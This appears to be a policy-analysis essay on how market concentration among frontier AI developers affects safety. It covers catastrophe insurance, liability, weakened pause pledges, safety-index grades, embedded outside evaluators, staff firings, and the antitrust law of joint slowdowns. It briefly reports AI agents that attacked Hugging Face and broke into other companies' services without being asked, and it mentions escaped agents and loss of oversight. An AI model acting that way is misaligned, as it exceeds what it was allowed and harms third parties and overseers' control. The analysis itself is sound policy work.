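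An insurer can inspect developers more easily when it has few customers. It makes sense for the insurer to spend $5 million a year on engineers to examine a developer whose premium is $10 million or more. If 300 small developers together paid $30 million, as much as three developers paying $10 million each, each small developer's premium would be $100,000, less than the cost of one engineer.

Competition between insurers could undo this. An insurer that inspects has to charge more than one that doesn't, and developers can choose the cheaper one. Trout therefore proposes that the law should require catastrophe cover in a form that encourages the few major developers to share one specialised insurer. Ideally this would be a mutual, which its customers own, so that each member would pay for the others' accidents and want them to be careful. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through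 an insurer that it owns alone, since the developer would still bear the risk itself. American nuclear operators have a comparable system. A shared insurer covers the first $500 million, and all operators must contribute after an accident, up to about $16 billion in total.

Conventional insurers have been moving away from covering AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to approve policies that exclude them, though AIG said it had no plans yet to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the American industry, offered optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. Such exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, which may find that neither their insurer nor their AI supplier will pay.

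Insurers fear AI losses partly because the market is concentrated among a few developers. Suppose 10,000 insured businesses each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million to an AI failure. If the failures are independent, insurers pay about $100 million every year and almost never more than $130 million. If all the businesses use one model and fail together, insurers pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of a hundred. With four equally popular models, bad years come about four times as often but cost $2.5 billion each. The average annual loss is the same in all three cases, but insurers need far more capital to survive a bad year if all the businesses depend on one supplier.

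### Harms beyond any developer's assets

Today's leading AI developers can pay for most of the accidents that have happened so far, and for some much larger ones. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 cost BP about $65 billion, and BP survived. That is close to a year of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate, but revenue isn't spare cash, and Anthropic has already promised its suppliers far more than $65 billion. In a bankruptcy, injured people would generally be paid after lenders whose loans are secured on the company's property.

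Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the richest of the developers, with net assets of about $325 billion at the end of 2024. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million, and at that price Alphabet's net assets would cover 25,000 deaths. An engineered pandemic that killed a million people would cause deaths valued at $13 trillion. Alphabet's shares are worth much more than its net assets, but most of that value is expected profit, which would disappear after such a disaster.

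No developer could pay for harms of this size, so the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a smaller accident happens, courts award punitive damages for the risk of a larger one. If an escaped AI agent did $10 million of damage but had a one in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion, a court could add the $1 billion of expected harm to the $10 million. Courts generally can't do this now, because punitive damages require proof of malice or something close to it. If legislatures changed that rule, the proposal would work best against developers rich enough to pay the extra $1 billion.

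## How companies' safety commitments have held up under rivalry

Damages can't deter a harm that no developer could pay for, so preventing such a harm depends on regulators and on what developers choose to do themselves. Many developers publish a safety policy, which names dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the precautions the company would then take. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists twelve such policies. Comparing successive versions of a company's policy shows which precautions the company was still willing to promise as competition grew. It shows less about what the company did, since a company can do more or less than its policy requires.

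### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if its safety measures fell behind. The requirement applied whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter standards that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the stricter standards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

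Anthropic's reason for not committing to pause alone is that the danger depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation hasn't arisen yet. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

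Under its new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models in two situations. These are roughly models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong safety case. It will also delay if all competitors with such models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic can't yet match them.

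Ten months earlier, OpenAI had made its own policy depend on what rivals do. It wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. An internal safety group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders decide. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI.

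Before releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a network, Google considers what other public models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low", according to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The policy doesn't list this consideration for releasing models that could automate AI research. The distinction makes sense because a terrorist whom Gemini refuses can use another model, whereas a model that escapes its developer's control is dangerous regardless of what other models can do.

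Even for misuse, Google's reasoning fails if every developer adopts it. Suppose three developers each release a model that helps with cyberattacks because the other two already have. Each can truthfully say that its model added little risk, but an attacker now has three models to choose from.

Under these clauses, the number of competitors directly affects precautions. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of having strong safeguards, two rivals both have them 81% of the time, but seven rivals all have them only 48% of the time. Anthropic's promise to match safe competitors would apply much less often in a market of eight developers than in one of three, and OpenAI's possible grounds for relaxing its rules would arise 52% of the time instead of 19%. But the careless rival could be an open-weight developer with almost no API revenue, so even a very high HHI doesn't mean that the leaders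 have only two rivals to worry about.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless. Anthropic can reply that it always described the policy as open to revision, and that under an April update it may still pause whenever it thinks it should. This reply is weak because any company may choose to pause, and the original promise was meant to oblige Anthropic to do so.

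The rewrite also added duties. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead mainly by citing the danger from other companies' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors, must both approve. Since April, the trust has also had the power to request outside reviews of these reports and the duty to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's (2026) version history.

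### Other reasons the policies changed

Anthropic's explanation fits the race models, in which a developer that slows down alone gives up its chance of winning and removes only part of the danger. But its AI models had also become more capable. On February 10, 2026, the company wrote that it was getting "increasingly difficult" to rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. If a model crossed that threshold, the old policy required Anthropic to identify the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Two weeks later, the company replaced the policy. The old thresholds may have become impossible to apply, or Anthropic may have given up a rule that was about to become burdensome.

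Delay had also become more expensive. If holding back a model cost Anthropic 5% of its sales, a month's delay would have cost about $23 million at its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and $283 million a year later. A monopolist with the same growth would also have faced a rising cost of delay. Politics had changed as well. The federal government opposed state AI laws and, in the month of the rewrite, moved to cut Anthropic off from military work.

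There is no comparison group, but comparing the developers with one another helps a little. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pause pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). In September 2026 Anthropic had 55% of API spending and Meta at most 5%, so a large market share doesn't seem to have protected or undermined these pledges.

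Other promises became stricter in the same period. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes an April 2026 update that tracks some risks earlier and requires stronger protection against model theft by insiders and well-resourced groups. Preventing theft also keeps a model away from competitors, while a pause loses customers to them. If rivalry shapes these policies, it should weaken promises to pause but not promises about security, which is roughly what happened. The growing cost of delay would produce much the same pattern, though, and new laws in California and the European Union explain part of the increase in disclosure.

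### Do the leaders take more care?

The AI Safety Index is the best-known comparison of companies' safety practices. For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, existing harms, and governance. They judged evidence gathered up to June 3 against fixed standards instead of ranking the companies. Each company's score is its average across the six areas on the US grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.

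| Company | Score | Grade, summer 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded |

The three leaders average 2.32 and the other six 0.75. The leaders also rank in the same order here as they do by share of API spending. This is the strongest evidence so far for the view that a market with more developers would include more careless ones.

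Overall company size doesn't explain the scores, since Google's parent company and Meta both have much higher revenue than Anthropic but score lower. Anthropic also published its original safety policy before it became dominant, in 2023, when it had about 12% of API spending. Business customers may prefer careful suppliers, or the most capable models may need more testing, and either could make the leading companies look more careful even if market power had no effect.

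A company can also raise its score on the index by being more open without being more careful. The four companies with the lowest scores are the four that didn't answer the institute's questionnaire, and answering is itself one of the indicators. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, a cause the institute campaigns for. The institute admits that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it has to assume company reports are true. It keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

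A separate tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents also found large differences, with open-weight models doing worst (Whitehead, 2026, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). Open-weight developers' low grades therefore probably reflect their models' behavior as well as missing paperwork.

No company scored above a C+, and even the three leaders got no better than a D+ for their preparation for extreme risks from future AI. Of the eight companies graded in both editions, four scored lower the second time and one scored higher. Two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, may explain some of the decline.

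None of the nine companies ran a human uplift trial on the flagship model the experts graded. Such a trial compares how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without the model's help. The German carmakers needed an agreement to make sure none of them cleaned exhaust better than the law required. AI developers may not need an agreement to skip uplift trials, because customers can't see whether a developer has run one, and a developer that skips the trial loses no business as long as its rivals skip it too.

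The institute also finished collecting its evidence before some of the most serious incidents. OpenAI's models broke into other companies' services in July, and Anthropic disclosed in October what Claude had done on real websites.

### Outside assessors

Rivalry can also push companies to take more care, which may be why they have recently given outside assessors access. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team's six members can publish their findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can still require METR to remove some sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

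OpenAI followed about a month later with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

The sequence resembles the copyright promises of 2023, which the leading developers matched within months. But the government may deserve as much credit as competition, because Anthropic had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

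METR has some independence as an assessor of Anthropic, because it can publish its disagreements with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

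The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Readers can't check this estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions and disclose the existence of the redactions.

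Anthropic said the redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Competition may have helped bring the assessors in, but it also limited what they could tell the public. A monopolist would have no rivals to hide this information from, though it might also have less reason to bring in assessors.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR shares a building with staff from AI companies, some of its employees have close friends at those companies, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Amodei had compared embedded assessors to bank supervisors, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment for the October assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic's policy also bars anyone with a financial stake in the company, or a close personal relationship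 with someone there, from the formal reviews of its risk reports. These measures address some of the conflicts of interest, but they don't give METR authority over Anthropic.

Having few developers makes this kind of oversight easier to staff. It also means METR now works inside two direct competitors, which could help it notice when one omits a precaution the other takes, if its confidentiality agreements let it use what it learns.

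### Staff and public critics

Employees know more about a company's precautions than any assessor does. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

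The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement over safety. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what information was shared. Punishing a leak can frighten other employees even when the company has a legitimate reason to do it.

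OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies in the AI Safety Index that have published a whistleblower policy. Even before these firings, reviewers thought OpenAI's record didn't live up to its policy, and they made the same complaint about Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba.

Concentration may make it riskier for researchers to speak up. Very few companies let researchers study unreleased frontier models, so someone who loses such a job has few similar employers to turn to. But the same companies compete hard for these specialists, and a reputation for silencing them would hurt recruitment. The firings alone can't show which effect is stronger.

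Anthropic faced a more public attack in November. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to stop promising a unilateral pause. The signatories included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). By November 24 the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* (2026).

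Four months earlier the index had ranked Anthropic first. Both judgements can be right, because Anthropic led the industry with only a C+. The statement put some commercial pressure on Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and could get a lower price if its reputation suffered.

This kind of pressure can also discourage companies from making safety commitments. Critics could accuse Anthropic of abandoning a promise only because it had made one. Mistral has the lowest score in the index, but it avoids that accusation because it has published no safety framework. If the public punishes companies more for breaking promises than for never making them, a cautious lawyer at any developer will advise making fewer commitments. California's fines for breaking a published framework give developers another reason to promise less.

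## Can competitors lawfully agree to slow down for safety?

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone because it believed a pause achieves little while rivals carry on. On September 12, 2026, its chief executive asked those rivals to slow down too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for doing so now: AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

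The plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators access much like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. The second step is the legally risky one, and Amodei acknowledged that parts of it would need government support. Under his proposal, developers would continue training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

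OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis each agreed publicly the same day, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Three of the four companies named in the lawsuit receive 95% of API spending, so a few people could speak for almost the whole API market within hours.

Amodei wanted the US government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI could start work without waiting for an exemption or a new law. Both could be right, since comparing test methods carries much less legal risk than agreeing on when to release a model.

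On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies that make them in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that subscriptions lose value when rivals agree to advance more slowly than competition would make them. They allege that most of the coordination took place on September 12, but that it began to take shape months earlier (Eastman, 2026, *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*).

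The subscribers don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December.

### Agreement or parallel statements

Because the Sherman Act forbids only agreements, the subscribers have to show that four public statements amounted to an agreement. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* says they accuse the companies of "publicly agreeing", which is unusual because most cartels try to hide their agreements.

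*Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) helps anyone alleging a conspiracy. A Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, named all eight as recipients, and asked each to impose the same minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. Nobody proved that the distributors had discussed the letter. The Supreme Court still found a conspiracy, because each distributor knew that the plan depended on all of them and went along with it. In his essay, Amodei also openly invited others to join a plan that needed everyone to take part.

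But the distributors knew exactly what the chain wanted and did it. The September essay set no speed, date or penalty for the second step, so it is hard to say what the other three companies accepted. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs who allege parallel behaviour must also allege facts that suggest an agreement. If they don't, a judge can dismiss the suit before the companies hand over any documents.

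The companies' later behaviour is mixed evidence of a deal to slow down. Google released four models in the seven weeks to November 18, which suggests it wasn't keeping such a promise. But Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September and that Amodei disclosed a training delay at Anthropic in November. The subscribers could argue that those two delays were part of the deal, although OpenAI said it paused because it needed more safeguards.

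In a market this small, the companies may not need an agreement to slow down. Competition law generally allows a firm to watch its rivals and adapt to what they do, and in Fudenberg and Koh's race model, two firms that watch each other can keep holding back without a contract. With thirty developers, at least one would probably carry on, and the rest would follow it. Evaluators embedded in the companies make watching easier, because a developer can trust a rival's slowdown more if outsiders confirm it. But the legal risk returns if an evaluator working inside two rivals carries assurances between them.

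### Condemned outright or weighed

If the subscribers prove an agreement, the court must then decide which standard to judge it by. US courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal *per se*, meaning they refuse to hear any justification. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a joint pause could fall into the first group, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

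Much depends on the design. Felstead compares versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities triggers a pause at other developers working on similar models:

| Version | What binds the developers | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure only | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything |
| Common auditor | Each developer's separate contract with the auditor | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still halts another's work |
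| Formal pact | A contract between the developers | High, because a court might refuse to hear the safety argument |

Commitment, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause effective, but they are also the best evidence that the competitors made an agreement. A lawyer can reduce the legal risk by weakening these features, but this also makes the pause less effective.

If a court did apply the rule of reason, the subscribers would first have to show harm to competition. Concentration would make that easier, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude had 93% of October's visits to seven large assistants, and a dissatisfied subscriber would have few alternatives. The companies would then have to show a benefit to competition. If they did, the subscribers could still win by proving that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.

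The second step is hardest for the companies because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees until a customer had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided that competition is good, and that judges could not make an exception for an industry in which competition seemed dangerous.

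The race models reach a very similar conclusion about AI. A developer that defended a joint delay by arguing that rivalry makes everyone careless would be making the engineers' argument, though with better mathematical support.

The decision does not rule out agreements that make competition work better. If the leading developers all published results from the same tests, customers could compare them, and developers would have a reason to compete on safety. A court could accept that as a benefit to the market. A joint six-month delay would be harder to defend on this ground, because its main beneficiaries might be people who never bought the product. The safety defence is therefore weakest for harm to third parties, which is also the harm that market pressure does least to prevent.

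Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause triggered by tests, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers have to advise it before anyone knows how a court would rule, and the possible damages are large. Suppose a slowdown made a subscription worth $1 a month less to 30 million Americans for a year. The loss would be $360 million, and US antitrust law triples damages, so the award would be about $1.1 billion. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from one company, which could not make the others contribute. The award would be over a thousand times California's maximum fine for one breach of a safety framework.

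The subscribers may never get that far, because they would have to prove that they received less than they would have without the agreement, and nobody knows which models the four companies would otherwise have released. Law360 reported that, in a separate California case, a federal judge dismissed ChatGPT users' antitrust claim that Microsoft had harmed them by making OpenAI use only Microsoft's cloud.

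A US waiver wouldn't make an agreement lawful in other countries. Article 101 of the EU treaty exempts some agreements that promote technical progress, but only if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable, and the agreement doesn't let the parties eliminate competition in much of the market. Companies with market shares this large would struggle to meet the last condition.

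### The government's answers

President Trump used social media to reject the September calls for regulation, and has described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", the Associated Press reported. On September 15, two Republican senators criticised the idea of antitrust exemptions for AI companies, according to Mark's blog post *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (2026).

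At a House hearing on the same day, a "liability exemption" was also rejected. This was most likely another name for the antitrust waiver, rather than protection from claims by people injured by the developers' products. Amodei had asked for permission to hold safety conversations with rivals, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption from antitrust liability so that they could slow development together. The two descriptions differ in scope, since Amodei's waiver was "narrow" and Law360 calls the exemption "broad". Neither request would have affected the families suing OpenAI over deaths.

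The administration used the term "moat-digging" to accuse the leading developers of using safety to keep competitors out. It preferred a voluntary accord, which six AI companies signed at the White House on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

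The accord is a joint commitment by direct competitors, so the government evidently doesn't object to all coordination on safety. The accord avoids the antitrust problem because it doesn't include a slowdown. Companies can hire auditors and brief their boards without delaying any releases.

Amodei then changed approach and, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace development more generally. Anthropic has also taken first steps alone. Both routes are legally safer than a pact. Felstead notes that companies obeying a statute are plainly not conspiring, and US law generally lets competitors lobby together, even for rules that would reduce competition. But Congress would have to pass the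 law, and the industry's record there has been poor. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, includes a section on OpenAI's wish to pace development too.

### The Banks-Schiff bill

A bill to create an exemption was already before Congress when Amodei wrote the first essay. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (2026) on July 23. A Republican and a Democrat led a companion bill in the House.

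The sponsors presented it mainly as a defence against China. A summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) says that Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. Such exchanges can be used to train a copy of a model, which is called distillation. If Anthropic could tell Google which accounts to block, both companies' models would be harder to copy.

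The bill would protect companies that share information about a covered risk and help each other deal with it, or that agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI to reduce such a risk. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes sharing threat information and coordinating "defensive measures", but doesn't mention joint delays, the most far-reaching part of the bill.

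The covered risks are theft or hostile use of AI by countries such as China, AI help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of human oversight, and AI self-improvement or weak security that creates these dangers. Both of Amodei's worries fit this list, but the harms that have most often reached the courts do not. For example, the bill would not protect the leading developers if they agreed on a common rule for handling conversations with suicidal teenagers.

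A company that relied on the exemption would have to meet several conditions:

- It must prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a covered risk, with at most an insubstantial part of the action serving another aim.
- Before a joint delay, it must tell the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing what the risk is and how far the restriction goes.
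- It must have internal controls that limit other uses of any information or help it receives.

The Justice Department could ask a court to stop the cooperation if the companies failed to prove their case, or if the agreement, however well intended, was likely to make the covered risks worse overall. Subscribers could still sue, and the companies would have to establish the exemption as a defence. The exemption would not cover the events of September 12 unless the companies had sent the department a notice first.

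The bill's safeguards have gaps. According to the sponsors' summary, price-fixing, market division, boycotts and monopolisation would all stay illegal, but the bill applies that explicit prohibition only to the clause on sharing information, not to the one on joint delays. A pact that delayed a model and fixed its price would probably fail the exclusive-purpose test anyway. A promise not to release open-weight models would be a harder case, because it could reduce a real danger while protecting the leading developers from their cheapest competitors.

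Companies would also need only to give notice, not get approval. The bill sets no waiting period, does not limit how long a delay can last, and does not require an outsider to check that the danger is real. The department would have to keep the notices from the public. There are good reasons not to publish instructions for misusing a model, but with complete secrecy, customers could not tell a safety delay from an ordinary one.

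Schiff and Banks also tried to add the exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. They filed an amendment to that bill ten days before introducing their own (Congressional Record, July 13, 2026), and the amendment probably contained the exemption. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year, but the effort seems to have stalled in later negotiations. The separate House bill has nine co-sponsors, five Republicans and four Democrats. AIP (2026), which tracks science legislation, lists no action on it since its introduction.

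### For and against an exemption

Schnabel and Crane make the fullest case for the bill in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. They disclose that their organisation, the Law Reform Institute, advised the sponsors on it. Their main evidence is that company lawyers stop useful conversations. Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, testified that its members had been cautious even in discussing how to detect distillation and hadn't discussed how to counter it.

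Some precautions work only if all competitors take them. Suppose three American developers have similar new models that are good at hacking. If two of them restrict access to trusted customers and the third doesn't, a foreign laboratory can copy the third developer's model. The first two lose sales and gain almost no security. A developer that gives the government 90 days to examine a model also falls two months behind a rival that gives it 30.

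Existing law offers little help to competitors that want to agree to slow down for safety. Felstead explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) that one statute applies the rule of reason to joint research and limits damages to actual losses, but excludes agreements that restrict output. Companies can ask the Justice Department how it would treat a particular plan, but Schnabel and Crane say the answer often takes months. In December 2024, the department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They have since asked for comments on a replacement, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, was among those that urged them to address AI safety.

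Schnabel and Crane want a statute because guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state governments. They cite cybersecurity, where the two agencies announced in 2014 that antitrust law shouldn't prevent companies from sharing information about threats. Companies remained nervous, and Congress passed an exemption the next year. That exemption is the model for the bill's clause on sharing information, but it is a weaker precedent for joint delays, because telling a competitor about a virus doesn't withhold a product from anyone.

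Fear of antitrust law also doesn't fully explain the lack of cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025 without an exemption, and Altman said in September that the companies could begin without one. Schnabel and Crane concede that commercial pressure and personal rivalries play a part.

Hanley and Rao called the companies' request a ruse. They are right at least that antitrust law does not stop a developer from slowing down by itself. The case for a waiver depends on the claim that slowing down alone is futile, and the companies making that claim would benefit from an agreed pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial races make AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning. An agreed pace would tend to preserve that lead.

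Companies have used safety as a pretext before. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, packed a meeting of a private standards association with new members, whose votes narrowly kept plastic conduit out of a widely used electrical code. The stated reason was fire risk. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying, because the association was private and its voting members had a financial interest in the outcome.

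In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether cooperation to slow the release of AI should get special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes seven unnamed respondents. Four wanted guidance from the agencies but no exemption, two opposed an exemption and didn't ask for guidance, and one would accept either an exemption or guidance. These answers don't establish what antitrust experts in general think, because there are only seven, they are anonymous, and the question suggested two replies.

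One respondent argued that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance when technology changes, while a statute may lock in rules that go out of date. Another thought *Professional Engineers* might bar any weighing of safety against competition, and feared that allowing it would bring many other social goals into antitrust cases. A third preferred direct regulation of frontier models, which would remove the need for companies to negotiate with one another. None of them solved the problem Schnabel and Crane raise, that reassurance from an agency wouldn't stop a private suit like the one filed in September.

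### Telling a safety agreement from a cartel

The small number of leading developers makes both a safety agreement and a cartel feasible. Only a few companies have to agree, each can monitor the others, and customers can't easily switch to a developer outside the agreement.

In the earlier example, a month of testing was worthwhile unless a rival launched in the meantime. If all the developers agree to test for a month, none loses business by it, and they all test. Suppose instead that each of three developers could spend $300 million on a better model whose only commercial effect would be to win customers from the other two. If they all agree not to build it, each saves $300 million and keeps its customers, who never get the better model. To an outsider, both agreements look like three companies releasing something late.

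Developers outside the agreement limit what either a cartel or a safety pause can achieve. The best open-weight model is about three months behind the leaders, so a longer joint delay could let its developer catch up, which would reduce the leaders' profit from a cartel and the safety gained from a pause. But developers that depend on distillation might also slow down, since they would have fewer new models to copy.

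Several features would help a court or regulator tell a safety agreement from a cartel. A safety agreement specifies the danger and ends when tests show that the danger has passed, while a cartel has no reason to stop. Its members can publish it and let outsiders inspect it. It restricts only what the danger requires, which does not include prices. It also leaves every member free to be more careful than the rest, which the German carmakers' agreement did not.

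| Feature | Amodei's September plan | Banks-Schiff bill |
|---|---|---|
| Public terms | Public, but not yet detailed | Notices stay secret |
| A named danger and an end point | General dangers, no end point | The notice must name the danger, but no end date is necessary |
| Outside verification | Embedded evaluators | Not required |
| No limits on price, or on output beyond the risk | Prices not mentioned, limits on pace undefined | Exclusive-purpose test, but the explicit ban on price-fixing covers only information sharing |
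| Someone with power to stop it | Nobody named | The Justice Department, through a court |

The plan and the bill partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Congress could require outside verification and an expiry date for every joint delay, extend the price-fixing ban to delays, and have the Justice Department publish a version of each notice without the dangerous technical details.
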